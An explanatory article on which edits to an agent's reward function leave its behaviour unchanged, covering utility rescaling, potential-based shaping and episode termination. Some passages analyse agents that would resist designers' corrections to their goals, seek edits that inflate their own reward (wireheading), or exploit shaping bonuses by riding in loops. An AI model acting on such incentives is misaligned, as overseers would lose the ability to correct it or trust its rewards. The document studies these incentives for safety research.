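# Which changes to its own reward function should an agent be indifferent to?

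## What does it mean to be indifferent to a change in a reward function?

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, an agent (a program or a machine that runs one) acts in steps and receives a number, called the reward, after each step. The reward function is the rule that produces this number, and designers use it to specify the agent's task. For example, a chess program might get 1 for a win and 0 otherwise, and it then learns to find moves that lead to more reward.

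Engineers correct mistakes in reward functions, rescale them to make training run more smoothly, or add bonuses for partial progress. An agent with access to its own software might also rewrite its own reward function. Replacing one reward function with another is an *edit*, whoever does it. Some edits leave the agent's best behaviour unchanged, while others amount to a new goal, and mathematicians and computer scientists have proved many results about which edits do which. In a separate literature, researchers, mostly in AI safety, study whether an agent would seek, resist or ignore a possible edit.

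### A robot and two parcels

The standard model of such an agent is the Markov decision process, or MDP. Suppose a warehouse robot at a loading dock has two parcels and time to deliver only one. It can deliver the small parcel immediately, for a reward of 3. To deliver the large one, it must first ride a lift, which gives a reward of 0, and then hand the parcel over upstairs, which gives a reward of 10. The shift ends after either delivery.

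An MDP describes this with *states* (at the dock, upstairs, shift over) and *actions* (take the small parcel, take the large one, hand it over). For each state and action it specifies the probability of each possible next state. Those probabilities depend only on the present state and action, and not on the route by which the robot got there, which is what the word "Markov" refers to. The reward function $R(s,a,s')$ assigns a number to each step from the state $s$, the action $a$ and the next state $s'$. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, write the whole model as

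$$(\mathcal{S}, \mathcal{A}, \tau, \mu_0, R, \gamma),$$

in which the first two items stand for the set of states and the set of actions, $\tau(s,a)$ is the distribution of the next state, and $\mu_0$ is the distribution of the starting state. The last item, $\gamma$, is the *discount factor*, a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much later rewards count. The *return* of a course of events is the sum of its rewards, each discounted by its delay:

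$$G = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t R(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}).$$

Every reward after the shift ends is zero, so the robot's sum has only a few terms. With $\gamma = 0.8$, the small parcel has a return of 3 and the large one has a return of $0 + 0.8 \times 10 = 8$. With $\gamma = 0.2$, the large parcel's return is only 2, so the robot does better with the small one. *Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2025), a paper on agents that accept correction, defines an agent's goal as the pair $(R, \gamma)$. The example shows why both belong in the goal, since changing $\gamma$ changes which parcel is better even though $R$ stays the same.

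A *policy*, written $\pi$, is a rule that says what the agent does in each state, possibly with the help of a coin or a die. Its *value function* $V_\pi(s)$ is the return the agent can expect if it starts in state $s$ and follows $\pi$. Its *Q-function* $Q_\pi(s,a)$ is the expected return if the agent first takes action $a$ and follows $\pi$ from then on. Two equations, the Bellman equations, tie them together:

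$$Q_\pi(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_{s' \sim \tau(s,a)}\big[R(s,a,s') + \gamma V_\pi(s')\big], \qquad V_\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi(s)}\big[Q_\pi(s,a)\big].$$

The value of being upstairs with the large parcel is 10, so taking that parcel at the dock has a Q-value of $0 + 0.8 \times 10 = 8$, compared with 3 for the small one. If the robot chose between them by tossing a fair coin, the value of being at the dock would be 5.5. If the handover upstairs failed half the time, and a failed handover earned nothing, the value of being upstairs with the large parcel would drop to 5 and the Q-value of taking it to 4, which is still higher than the small parcel's 3.

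An *optimal policy* has the highest expected return, averaged over the possible starting states. There can be several optimal policies, but they all have the same value function and Q-function. Expected return also ranks every other policy.

### Rewards for steps, utilities for histories

Economists and philosophers more often describe goals with a *utility function* than with a reward function, and people writing about artificial agents often use the two terms interchangeably. A utility function over histories assigns one number to a whole course of events. The return is a special case in which that number is a sum of contributions that each depend on a single step.

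Some goals do not break up in that way. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) gives the example of the task "always go in the same direction". If a Markovian reward makes always going left and always going right both optimal, then both actions are optimal in every state, so a policy that mixes them is also optimal, even though it fails the task. A utility function over histories can express the task by giving 1 to histories with a single direction and 0 to the rest. Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) proved in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* that Markovian rewards cannot express some tasks, whether a task is defined as a set of acceptable behaviours, a ranking of behaviours or a ranking of courses of events. Adding information to the state, such as the first direction taken, often fixes the problem.

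Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out exactly when a goal does break up into rewards for steps. They start from preferences over lotteries whose prizes are histories. If the preferences obey the four classical axioms of von Neumann and Morgenstern (completeness, transitivity, independence and continuity), then some utility function $u$ represents them, and it is unique up to a positive affine transformation, that is, up to multiplying by a positive number and adding a constant. A reward that depends only on the latest step requires a fifth axiom. In terms of utilities, putting the same step $t$ in front of two possible futures $A$ and $B$ must scale the difference between them by a factor that depends on $t$ alone:

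$$u(t \cdot A) - u(t \cdot B) = \gamma(t)\,\big[u(A) - u(B)\big].$$

The direction task breaks this rule. A future of lefts and a future of rights are equally good on their own, so the right-hand side is zero. But if both are preceded by one step to the left, only the future of lefts still completes the task. Where the axiom holds, the theorem gives $u(t \cdot h) = r(t) + \gamma(t)\,u(h)$ for any history $h$, which is the return with a discount factor that may vary from step to step.

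According to the essay *Utility versus Reward function*, utility functions are in practice most useful to someone who knows which outcomes are ideal, and reward functions to someone who knows the best local moves. The more important difference for edits is that a reward is something the agent receives, whereas a utility function can score the state of the world directly. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016) illustrates this with chess. An agent with a utility function over board positions would try to reach a winning position, while an agent that maximises reward would try to make its sensors report the highest reward. (Wireheading means getting reward by taking control of the process that produces it.) *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) treats the reward-maximiser as a special case of a utility-maximiser,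 in which the utility at each moment equals the last reward received.

### The function that runs and the function the designers intended

An ordinary MDP contains one reward function, which never changes, so it cannot represent an edit to that function. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) represents edits by distinguishing two reward functions. The *implemented* reward function produces the agent's rewards. It is typically a piece of software, and it may differ from one time step to the next. The *intended* reward function is the one the designers want optimised. In state $S_t$, the agent observes the reward $R(S_t; \Theta_t)$, while the designers care about $R(S_t; \Theta_*)$, where $\Theta_t$ stands for the settings of the implemented function at time $t$ and $\Theta_*$ for the intended settings.

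Their running example is a grid on which an agent can push rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The designers want only diamonds there, but the implemented reward function mistakenly rewards rocks at first. The user corrects the mistake if the agent walks past. Two tiles also control the reward settings. Stepping on one flips the reward for rocks between −1 and +1, and stepping on the other does the same for diamonds. Both the user's correction and the agent's detour over the tiles change the implemented reward function, and a plain MDP does not distinguish the first as maintenance from the second as tampering. The modeller has to specify which part of the environment counts as the reward function and what the designers assumed about it, such as that the agent would not avoid the user.

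Similarly, Hudson's paper includes the agent's current goal in the state, along with everything else. An edit to the goal is then a transition like any other, and the agent's actions can make it more or less likely.

All of this assumes that an agent uses its reward function to choose its actions. An idealised planner does so by definition, but whether a trained neural network does is an empirical question. The essay *Reward is not the optimization target* argues against assuming that it does, because reward during training shapes the computations a network tends to perform, and the resulting network need not have reward as a goal at all. Theorems about what an agent would do to "its own" reward function therefore apply to a trained model only to the extent that the model resembles the planner.

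### Behaviour, preference and design

The question of which edits an agent should be indifferent to can be about its behaviour, its preferences, or what its designers ought to build. The answers can differ for the same edit.

An agent is behaviourally indifferent to an edit if it would act the same way after the edit as before. Skalse and colleagues make this precise by treating two reward functions as equivalent, for a given purpose, if something computed from them, such as the set of optimal policies, is the same for both. An edit that keeps the set of optimal policies is *policy-invariant*. An edit that keeps the ranking of all policies is *order-preserving*, which is a stricter condition. Suppose the warehouse robot could also stand idle for a reward of 0. Raising that reward to 5 would leave the large parcel as the best choice, so the edit is policy-invariant. But idling would now rank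 above delivering the small parcel, so the edit is not order-preserving. The difference matters when a learning algorithm stops short of the optimum.

The invariance theorems are about whether an agent that has the old reward function for its whole life would act like one that always has the new function. Neither agent's function is ever edited, so the theorems directly answer only the question about behaviour.

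The question about preference puts the edit inside the agent's life, as something that may or may not happen tomorrow and that today's actions can influence. To say that an agent cares about an edit means no more than that it expects a better or worse future with the edit than without it, and would choose its actions accordingly. Take an edit that doubles every reward before the robot's shift begins:

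$$3 < 8 \quad\text{and}\quad 6 < 16, \quad\text{but}\quad 16 > 8.$$

The robot takes the large parcel whether or not its reward function is doubled. But if it counts the reward it will receive, it prefers 16 to 8, so it has a reason to bring the doubling about. If it instead scores tomorrow's delivery with today's function, the delivery is worth 8 in both cases and it has no such reason. Everitt and colleagues (2016) call an agent *hedonistic* if it judges future events by whatever function it will have then, and *realistic* if it judges them by its present function and foresees how an edit will change its later choices.

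The reverse mismatch also occurs. If an edit swaps the two returns, the small parcel brings 8 and the large one brings 3.

| Edit before the shift | Parcel the robot then takes | Return by the function in force then | Return by the present function |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Large | 8 | 8 |
| Double every reward | Large | 16 | 8 |
| Swap the two returns | Small | 8 | 3 |

The swap reverses what the robot does, but a hedonistic robot is indifferent to it because it collects 8 either way. A realistic robot would lose 5 from the swap, so it would give up some reward to prevent it. So for a hedonistic agent, unchanged behaviour is neither necessary nor sufficient for indifference. A realistic agent is easier to predict from the theorems, because it loses nothing when an edit leaves its later choices unchanged and has no side effects.

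For designers, "should" concerns which objective they ought to give the agent, rather than what follows from the objective it already has. Hudson lists three reasons for changing a goal after it has been set. The designers may have specified it badly, as when training for user approval made language models sycophantic. The agent may have learned something other than the specified goal, or something that goes wrong in unfamiliar situations. Or the designers may now want something different. Designers would like the agent to be indifferent to these edits, but they are the ones a realistic agent has the most reason to resist, because they are meant to change its behaviour and almost any goal is less likely to be achieved once the agent stops pursuing it.

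Indifference to every edit may be undesirable, however, because an agent with no stake in its reward function will not guard it against a software fault or a careless keystroke. Everitt and colleagues (2021) treat this as a trade-off, in which the better design depends on whether protecting the function from accidents matters more than letting the user change it. Hudson defines a *corrigible* goal as one that gives the agent no incentive to avoid updates sent through designated channels. Under this definition, the agent may still resist changes that arrive any other way.

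## When does rescaling or shifting the numbers change nothing?

The simplest edits multiply every number by the same factor or add the same amount to all of them. For utilities, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern worked out the effect of such edits in the 1940s. Their theorem is about an agent that chooses between *lotteries*, which are options that lead to various outcomes with known probabilities. If the agent's preferences obey the four classical axioms, it ranks lotteries by the expected value of some utility function $u$. Another function $v$ ranks every lottery in the same way if and only if

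$$v(x) = a\,u(x) + b \quad\text{with } a > 0$$

for every outcome $x$, which makes $v$ a positive affine transformation of $u$.

### Why only the unit and the zero are free

It takes one line of algebra to show that a positive affine transformation is harmless. If a lottery leads to outcome $x_i$ with probability $p_i$, then, because the probabilities add up to 1,

$$\sum_i p_i\,\big(a\,u(x_i) + b\big) = a \sum_i p_i\,u(x_i) + b.$$

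The edit therefore multiplies the gap between any two lotteries by $a$, and $b$ cancels. Since $a$ is positive, whichever lottery was better before is still better.

An example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) shows why no other edit works. Someone prefers a holiday in Cardiff to one in Bangkok, and Bangkok to Amsterdam. They are also indifferent between Bangkok and a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam. Any utility function $v$ that represents these preferences must satisfy

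$$v(\text{Bangkok}) = \tfrac{1}{4}\,v(\text{Amsterdam}) + \tfrac{3}{4}\,v(\text{Cardiff}).$$

If Amsterdam gets 0 and Cardiff gets 1, Bangkok has to get 0.75. If Amsterdam gets 1 and Cardiff gets 5, Bangkok has to get 4, and the new function is $4u + 1$. Lotteries determine the number for every other outcome in the same way. We can freely choose the numbers for only two outcomes, which amounts to choosing a zero and a unit.

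Temperature scales have the same freedom, as the textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* points out. Ten degrees Celsius is 50 degrees Fahrenheit, and 20 degrees Celsius is 68 degrees Fahrenheit, so the second temperature is twice the first on only one of the scales. It is equally meaningless to say that one outcome has twice the utility of another. The quantity that does not depend on the choice of scale is a ratio of differences,

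$$\frac{u(x) - u(z)}{u(y) - u(z)},$$

because $b$ cancels in each difference and $a$ cancels in the fraction. In an example from Arbital's *Utility function*, an agent assigns 0 to no ice cream, 5 to vanilla and 8 to chocolate. The meaningful content of these numbers is that the step from vanilla to chocolate is 60% as large as the step from nothing to vanilla. The 8 means nothing on its own, and there is no fact about how much utility an agent has collected over its life.

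An edit that keeps the outcomes in the same order can still change an agent's choices. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell et al., 2022) describes a choice between a safe action with a reward of 0 and a risky one with an equal chance of 11 or −10. The risky action is better because its expected reward is 0.5. If the 11 becomes a 9, the outcomes stay in the same order, but the risky action's expected reward falls to −0.5, so the safe action is now better. Someone asked only which outcome they preferred would give the same answers in both cases, so we couldn't tell from those answers which action was best.

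The theorem requires agreement on every possible lottery, so an agent with few options can tolerate more changes to its utilities without ranking those options differently. Suppose the ice-cream eater only ever chooses between vanilla for certain, a 50% chance of chocolate and a 70% chance of chocolate. As Arbital notes, changing chocolate from 8 to 8.1 would not affect its ranking of these three, even though the change is not affine. The ranking would change if the agent were also offered a 62.5% chance of chocolate, which ties with vanilla when chocolate is 8 and beats it when chocolate is 8.1.

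### An edit that misses an outcome

*Quick puzzle about utility functions under affine transformations* (Liron, 2016) gives an example that seems to contradict the theorem, which implies that adding a constant doesn't change an agent's preferences. An agent assigns 3 to vanilla and 8 to chocolate, so it prefers a 50% chance of chocolate, worth 4, to vanilla for certain. Adding 4 to both numbers gives 7 and 12. Half of 12 is 6, which is less than 7, so the agent now seems to prefer the vanilla.

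Commenters on the post found the mistake. The gamble can also result in no ice cream, and the calculation leaves that outcome's utility at 0. An affine transformation has to change it too, from 0 to 4. The gamble is then worth $0.5 \times 12 + 0.5 \times 4 = 8$, which is still more than 7.

Leaving the third outcome at 0 changes the agent's preferences, because no choice of $a$ and $b$ takes 0, 3 and 8 to 0, 7 and 12. With the original numbers, chocolate is 2.67 times as far above nothing as vanilla is, so the agent accepts any gamble with more than a 37.5% chance of chocolate. After the partial edit, the ratio is only 1.71 and the chance has to exceed 58.3%. The agent therefore accepts the 50% gamble before the edit and rejects it afterward.

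Designers of reward functions can easily make the same mistake. The warehouse robot's two parcels also have returns of 3 and 8. Suppose the handover upstairs fails half the time, so the large parcel is worth 4 in expectation. To reward success more generously, the designers then add 4 to the reward for the small parcel and 5 to the reward for the large one, because a bonus of 5 is worth 4 after discounting. A failed handover still earns nothing. The small parcel is now worth 7 and the large one $0.8 \times 0.5 \times 15 = 6$, so the robot stops attempting the large parcel. The bonus would not have changed the robot's choice if a failed handover had earned the extra 5 too.

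### From utilities to rewards

The return is a utility function over histories, so the theorem applies to it. An edit to the rewards that turns every return $G$ into $aG + b$, with $a > 0$, preserves the ranking of all policies, including which ones are best.

Multiplying every reward by a number $c$ multiplies every return by $c$. If $c$ is positive, the ranking of policies doesn't change. If $c$ is zero, every policy has a return of zero, so the agent has no reason to prefer the intended behaviour to any other. If $c$ is negative, the ranking reverses. The robot's returns of 3 and 8 would become −3 and −8, and it would deliver the small parcel.

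Adding a constant is more complicated, because the designers add it to the reward for each step, whereas the theorem is about adding it to the whole return. If the task never ends, an extra $b$ per step raises every return by

$$b + \gamma b + \gamma^2 b + \cdots = \frac{b}{1-\gamma}.$$

With $\gamma = 0.8$, adding 1 to the reward at every step adds 5 to the return of every policy, so the ranking of policies doesn't change. The ranking also stays the same if every episode has the same fixed length.

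If the agent's actions affect when the episode ends, adding a constant to the reward at each step favors longer episodes, which collect it more often. Suppose an agent loses 1 per step and can reach a prize of 10 in two steps or a prize of 12 in five. Without discounting, the near prize is better, by 8 to 7. Adding 1 to the reward at each step cancels the loss and makes the far prize better, by 12 to 10. Any addition of more than 1/3 per step reverses the ranking.

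| Edit | Two steps to a prize of 10 | Five steps to a prize of 12 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | 7 |
| Add 1 per step until the agent reaches a prize | 10 | 12 |
| Add 1 per step for ten steps, whatever happens | 18 | 17 |

The last row shows that the constant is harmless if it continues after the agent has finished. But by the usual convention, the reward after an episode ends is always 0. This zero plays the same role as the missing ice cream in Liron's puzzle, because the edit shifts every reward except this one.

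Adding a larger constant to the reward for each step can reverse which policy is best. Knox and colleagues describe a grid on which an agent loses 1 for each step until it reaches a goal, so its best policy is to get there quickly. If the agent gains 1 for each step instead, its best policy is never to reach the goal. Any agent that earns a positive reward just for continuing has a similar reason to keep its episode going.

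This happens in practice when a program learns a reward function from people's choices between short clips of behaviour. The standard method assumes that people tend to prefer the clip with the higher total reward. Both clips have the same length, so an extra constant per step adds the same amount to each total and cancels out. The choices therefore contain no information about the constant, and the program may learn any value for it, including one that makes the agent avoid its goal. Knox and colleagues found that, without a fix, this method performed catastrophically on grid tasks of variable length, with both simulated and human choices. They suspect this problem is part of why researchers often force all tasks to have a fixed length.

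A remedy in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) is to treat a finished task as continuing forever with a reward of 0. Clips can then run past the end of the task, and the zeros give the program a fixed point for measuring the other rewards. The paper also covers an agent that uses the learned function to score its actions and takes the highest-scoring action in each state. Adding a constant, such as 1, to every score does not change this agent's behaviour, but it can if the agent treats the scores as rewards and adds them up over time.

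The familiar statement that behaviour is invariant to positive affine transformations of *reward* needs a qualification. In *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) adopted the "positive linear transformation familiar from utility theory" and added potential shaping, which rewards the agent for moving between states according to a score for each state. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) restates their theorem for discounted tasks that never end. For tasks that do end, it adds the condition that what remains of the extra rewards at the end must not depend on the agent's actions. Adding a constant to the reward at every step violates this condition whenever the agent can influence how long the task lasts.

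Skalse and colleagues proved that the uniqueness theorem has an exact counterpart for rewards. An agent's preferences over lotteries of histories determine its reward function up to positive scaling, arbitrary changes to the rewards on steps the agent can never reach, and potential shaping that adds the same constant to every return.

### When the numbers go into a sum

A positive factor is harmless only if it multiplies everything that the agent is trying to maximise. Suppose an agent is unsure which of two reward functions is the right one, and gives each a probability of one half. Under $R_1$, action A pays 4 and action B pays 0. Under $R_2$, A pays 0 and B pays 3. The agent picks A, because

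$$\tfrac12 \times 4 + \tfrac12 \times 0 = 2 \quad\text{and}\quad \tfrac12 \times 0 + \tfrac12 \times 3 = 1.5.$$

Doubling $R_2$ would not change the choice of an agent that was certain of $R_2$, but it makes this agent value B at $\tfrac12 \times 6 = 3$ and pick it over A. The agent would make the same choice if it had instead come to think $R_2$ twice as likely as $R_1$. Adding 10 to the reward of both actions under $R_2$ would not change its choice, since it would raise the value of each action by 5.

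The uniqueness theorem leaves each function's unit arbitrary, so it cannot determine the right relative scale. Rescaling both functions to run from 0 to 1 makes A and B tie. But this adds an assumption about how much is at stake under each function, and another way of standardising them could favour A or B.

A hedonistic agent makes a similar comparison when it considers an edit to itself. The robot that preferred a return of 16 with its rewards doubled over a return of 8 without the change was comparing numbers from two different reward functions. If those numbers only represented its preferences between deliveries, comparing them would be meaningless, like comparing the 16 in 16°F with the 8 in 8°C. The comparison makes sense only if the agent wants the reward itself.

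Penalties raise the same issue. Suppose taking the large parcel scratches the warehouse floor, and the designers subtract a penalty of 6 from its return. The large parcel is then worth $8 - 6 = 2$, so the robot takes the small one, which is worth 3. If someone later doubles the delivery rewards but forgets the penalty, the large parcel is worth $16 - 6 = 10$ and the small one 6, so the robot scratches the floor, because doubling the rewards has in effect halved the penalty. Knox and colleagues warn of this in training, where rescaling a learned reward function can disturb other terms in the quantity that training minimises.

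Some agents have a second term built into their objective. A maximum-entropy agent, for example, maximises its return plus a bonus for acting unpredictably, so it takes better actions more often but doesn't always take the best one. If the bonus is large enough that the robot takes the large parcel 62% of the time, doubling every reward without changing the bonus raises this to 73%, even though the ranking of the parcels stays the same. Skalse and colleagues therefore don't include positive scaling in their list of edits that leave such an agent's policy unchanged.

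Sums of utilities across several agents or people have no natural scale either. Suppose two people both have the holiday preferences described above, including the indifference between Bangkok and a 3/4 chance of Cardiff, and we have one trip to each city to give away. If both people's utilities run from 0 to 1, the total is 1.75 whoever goes to Cardiff. If the second person's run from 0 to 100, the total is 100.75 when that person goes to Cardiff and only 76 otherwise. This change of scale wouldn't affect either person's own choices. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that one of them may love Cardiff while the other merely dislikes it less than the alternatives, and their preferences between lotteries would not reveal the difference. Adding a constant to one person's utilities doesn't affect the comparison here, because it changes both totals by the same amount. But if the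 options involved different numbers of people, adding a positive constant for each person would favour the larger group, just as adding one for each step favours the longer episode.

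## Which extra rewards leave the best behaviour unchanged?

Designers usually want to add a reward that depends on what the agent does, rather than a constant. An agent that gets a reward only at the end of a long task may act at random for a long time before it first succeeds, and until then it has no reward to learn from. A common remedy is *reward shaping*, which means giving the agent a bonus for partial progress during training. If the bonus for a step is $F(s,a,s')$, the agent trains on $R' = R + F$, but the designers still judge it by $R$, so they need a bonus that makes the task easier to learn without changing which policies are optimal.

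### A cyclist that rode in circles

In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained a simulated cyclist to balance and ride to a goal. In their first experiments, they rewarded it for riding towards the goal but did not penalise it for riding away. The cyclist learned to ride in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point. It collected the bonus on the part of each circle that led towards the goal and lost nothing on the rest.

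A simplified version has four positions on a one-way circular track. Its numbers are adapted from a lecture on the paper by Ng and colleagues. The cyclist starts at position 1, and each step forward gives a reward of −1. At position 4, the cyclist can either continue to position 1 or take an exit to the goal, which gives a reward of 100. Without discounting, the best policy is to ride three steps and take the exit, for a return of 97.

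With a bonus of 3 for every step forward along the track, each of these steps gives a reward of 2 instead of −1. Each lap then adds 8 to the return, so the cyclist can always increase its return by riding one more lap before it leaves. Mild discounting does not solve the problem. With $\gamma = 0.99$, riding in circles forever has a return of $2/(1-0.99) = 200$, while going straight to the goal has a return of about 103. Going straight to the goal is better only if $\gamma$ is below 0.98.

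In *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026) reproduced the failure with neural networks that had to cross small grid worlds. They rewarded the agent whenever its straight-line distance to the goal shrank and did not penalise it when the distance grew. None of the 20 agents they trained this way learned the task, and almost all of their final test episodes contained loops. An agent could step forward, turn around, step back and turn around again. Repeating this forever was worth about 2 in reward, roughly what it could get by going to the goal.

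### Paying for changes in potential

Ng and colleagues solved the problem by making the agent pay the bonus back when it undoes its progress. The designers assign a number $\Phi(s)$, called the *potential*, to every state, and the bonus for a step is

$$F(s,a,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

Potential is like height on a hillside. The agent gets a bonus for climbing and a matching penalty for descending, so it gets no net bonus from walking in a loop. Without discounting, potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9 on the circular track still give a bonus of 3 for each of the first three steps, but riding on from position 4 to position 1 now brings an extra penalty of 9. The bonuses and penalty cancel, leaving a total reward of −4 for the lap. If the goal has a potential of 0, the cyclist also loses 9 when it takes the exit, so its return for going straight to the goal is 97, as it was without the bonus.

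The factor $\gamma$ makes the same cancellation work with discounting. Over three steps, the discounted bonuses add up to

$$\big[\gamma\Phi(s_1) - \Phi(s_0)\big] + \gamma\big[\gamma\Phi(s_2) - \Phi(s_1)\big] + \gamma^2\big[\gamma\Phi(s_3) - \Phi(s_2)\big] = \gamma^3\Phi(s_3) - \Phi(s_0).$$

Every potential in the middle appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. Mathematicians call such a sum telescoping. After $T$ steps, only the two ends remain:

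$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t F(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}) = \gamma^T\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0).$$

The first term shrinks to zero if the task never ends, $\gamma$ is less than 1 and the potentials are bounded. The total bonus is then $-\Phi(s_0)$, which depends only on the starting state. The agent does not choose that state, so the bonus cannot favour one policy over another.

This gives the theorem of Ng and colleagues that adding a potential-based bonus leaves the set of optimal policies unchanged for any base reward function and any transition probabilities. According to the course notes *Reward Shaping* (2023), Evan Porteus established a similar result in 1975.

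The potential does not have to be accurate. The table shows the warehouse robot's rewards with three different potentials. The discount factor is 0.8, and the potential after the shift is always 0.

| | No bonus | Rough guess: dock 1, upstairs 5 | Exact values: dock 8, upstairs 10 | Bad guess: dock 0, upstairs −20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for delivering the small parcel | 3 | 2 | −5 | 3 |
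| Reward for riding the lift with the large parcel | 0 | 3 | 0 | −16 |
| Reward for handing over the large parcel | 10 | 5 | 0 | 30 |
| Return from the small parcel | 3 | 2 | −5 | 3 |
| Return from the large parcel | 8 | 7 | 0 | 8 |

The large parcel is better by 5 in every column. With the bad guess, the robot loses 16 for riding the lift but gets all of it back at the handover, after discounting. The system in *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) relies on this property. It gets its potentials from a model that interprets images and text, and errors in those potentials cannot change which policies are best.

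A good potential can still make the task much easier. Ng and colleagues pointed out that the ideal choice for $\Phi(s)$ is the return that an optimal policy would get from $s$. In the column with exact values, the right action always has a reward of 0 and the wrong one an immediate reward of −5, so the robot could choose correctly without looking ahead. Designers rarely know these values, but they can estimate them. For a grid on which each step gives a reward of −1 and a move succeeds 80% of the time, Ng and colleagues used minus the number of steps to the goal, divided by 0.8. Wiewiora (2003) proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that, for some simple learning algorithms, a potential has the same effect as initial guesses about the value of each state.

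Small changes to the formula can change which behaviour is best. If the designers leave out $\gamma$ and give an extra reward of $\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$, with a potential of −30 upstairs and 0 elsewhere, the robot loses 30 in the lift and gets 30 back one step later, which discounting reduces to 24. The large parcel's return falls from 8 to 2, so the robot takes the small one.

The potentials must also be bounded. *Calculus on MDPs* (Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave, 2022) describes an agent that starts at zero on the number line and moves away from it forever, either left or right. Suppose $\gamma = 0.5$ and the designers add a reward of 1 for every step to the right. This bonus has the form $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ if the potentials are 0, 2, 6, 14 and so on to the right, and 0 to the left. But the potentials grow so fast that $\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)$ approaches 2 instead of 0 as the agent moves right.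 The bonus therefore adds 2 to the return from going right, which can change the agent's choice.

### The proof from the Bellman equation

Telescoping is the quickest way to see why the theorem holds. Ng and colleagues' proof works one step at a time instead, and it also gives the new value of every action. It starts from the Bellman equation for $Q^*$, the Q-function of an optimal policy:

$$Q^*(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_{s'}\Big[R(s,a,s') + \gamma \max_{a'} Q^*(s',a')\Big].$$

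Subtract $\Phi(s)$ from both sides. Then add $\gamma\Phi(s')$ inside the brackets and subtract it again, which changes nothing. Because $\Phi(s')$ does not depend on the next action $a'$, the subtraction can go inside the maximum:

$$Q^*(s,a) - \Phi(s) = \mathbb{E}_{s'}\Big[R(s,a,s') + \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s) + \gamma \max_{a'} \big(Q^*(s',a') - \Phi(s')\big)\Big].$$

The first three terms in the brackets are the shaped reward $R'(s,a,s')$. If we write $\hat{Q}(s,a)$ for $Q^*(s,a) - \Phi(s)$, the equation becomes

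$$\hat{Q}(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_{s'}\Big[R'(s,a,s') + \gamma \max_{a'} \hat{Q}(s',a')\Big].$$

This is the Bellman equation for the shaped reward function. With $\gamma < 1$ and bounded rewards, it has only one bounded solution, so $\hat{Q}$ must be the optimal Q-function for $R'$. In each state $s$, shaping therefore subtracts the same number, $\Phi(s)$, from the value of every action, so the same actions have the highest value before and after shaping.

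### Every policy's value moves by the same amount

The same steps work for any policy $\pi$, if we replace the maximum with the average over the actions that $\pi$ takes:

$$V'_\pi(s) = V_\pi(s) - \Phi(s).$$

Potential shaping therefore keeps all policies in the same order, which is more than the theorem about optimal policies requires. Near-optimal policies also stay near-optimal, because the difference in value between any policy and the best one doesn't change. With the rough guess in the table, the optimal value at the dock drops from 8 to 7, and the value of choosing a parcel by tossing a coin drops from 5.5 to 4.5, so the coin toss still falls short of the best policy by 2.5.

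Shaping does change a policy's return as a percentage of the best return. The coin toss gets 69% before shaping and 64% after. If the potentials are the exact values, the best return is 0 and the percentage is undefined. As with utilities, only differences between policies' returns keep their meaning after shaping.

Shaping also changes the size of the return, by an amount that depends on the starting state. With the rough guess, the value of being upstairs with the large parcel falls from 10 to 5, and the value of being at the dock falls from 8 to 7. The robot still has no reason to stay at the dock, because the bonus for riding the lift makes up the difference. But an agent that judges changes by the reward it will receive can care which potential its designers install, because a lower potential at its starting state gives it a higher return.

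Adding a constant to the reward for each step of an endless task is a special case of potential shaping. Designers can add $b$ per step by setting every potential to $-b/(1-\gamma)$. With $\gamma = 0.8$ and $b = 1$, every potential is −5, so each step earns a bonus of $0.8 \times (-5) + 5 = 1$.

### What happens when an episode ends

If an episode ends after $T$ steps, the term $\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)$ does not vanish. It depends on where and when the episode ends, and the agent can often influence both.

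Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, gives an example in which an agent chooses between two final states. One pays 0 and has a potential of 1,000, and the other pays 100 and has a potential of 10. The agent's present state has a potential of 0. With a discount factor of 0.8, the shaped rewards are

$$0 + 0.8 \times 1000 = 800 \quad\text{and}\quad 100 + 0.8 \times 10 = 108,$$

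so the agent gives up the real reward of 100 for a bonus. The same thing happens for any $\gamma$ above 10/99, or about 0.1.

The solution is to give every final state a potential of 0. The total bonus is then $-\Phi(s_0)$ again, however the episode ends, because the last step offsets any gain or loss from earlier changes in potential. If a state ends some episodes but not others, perhaps because time sometimes runs out there, its potential has to be 0 only in the episodes it ends.

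Giving no bonus on the last step, as Grześ had suggested in earlier work, does not always leave the best behaviour unchanged. Suppose the potential is −10 upstairs and 0 elsewhere. The warehouse robot loses 8 when it rides the lift. If the handover then has no bonus, the large parcel is worth $-8 + 0.8 \times 10 = 0$, and the robot takes the small one. If the potential is 0 after the shift, the handover earns a bonus of 10, which after discounting brings the large parcel's return back to 8.

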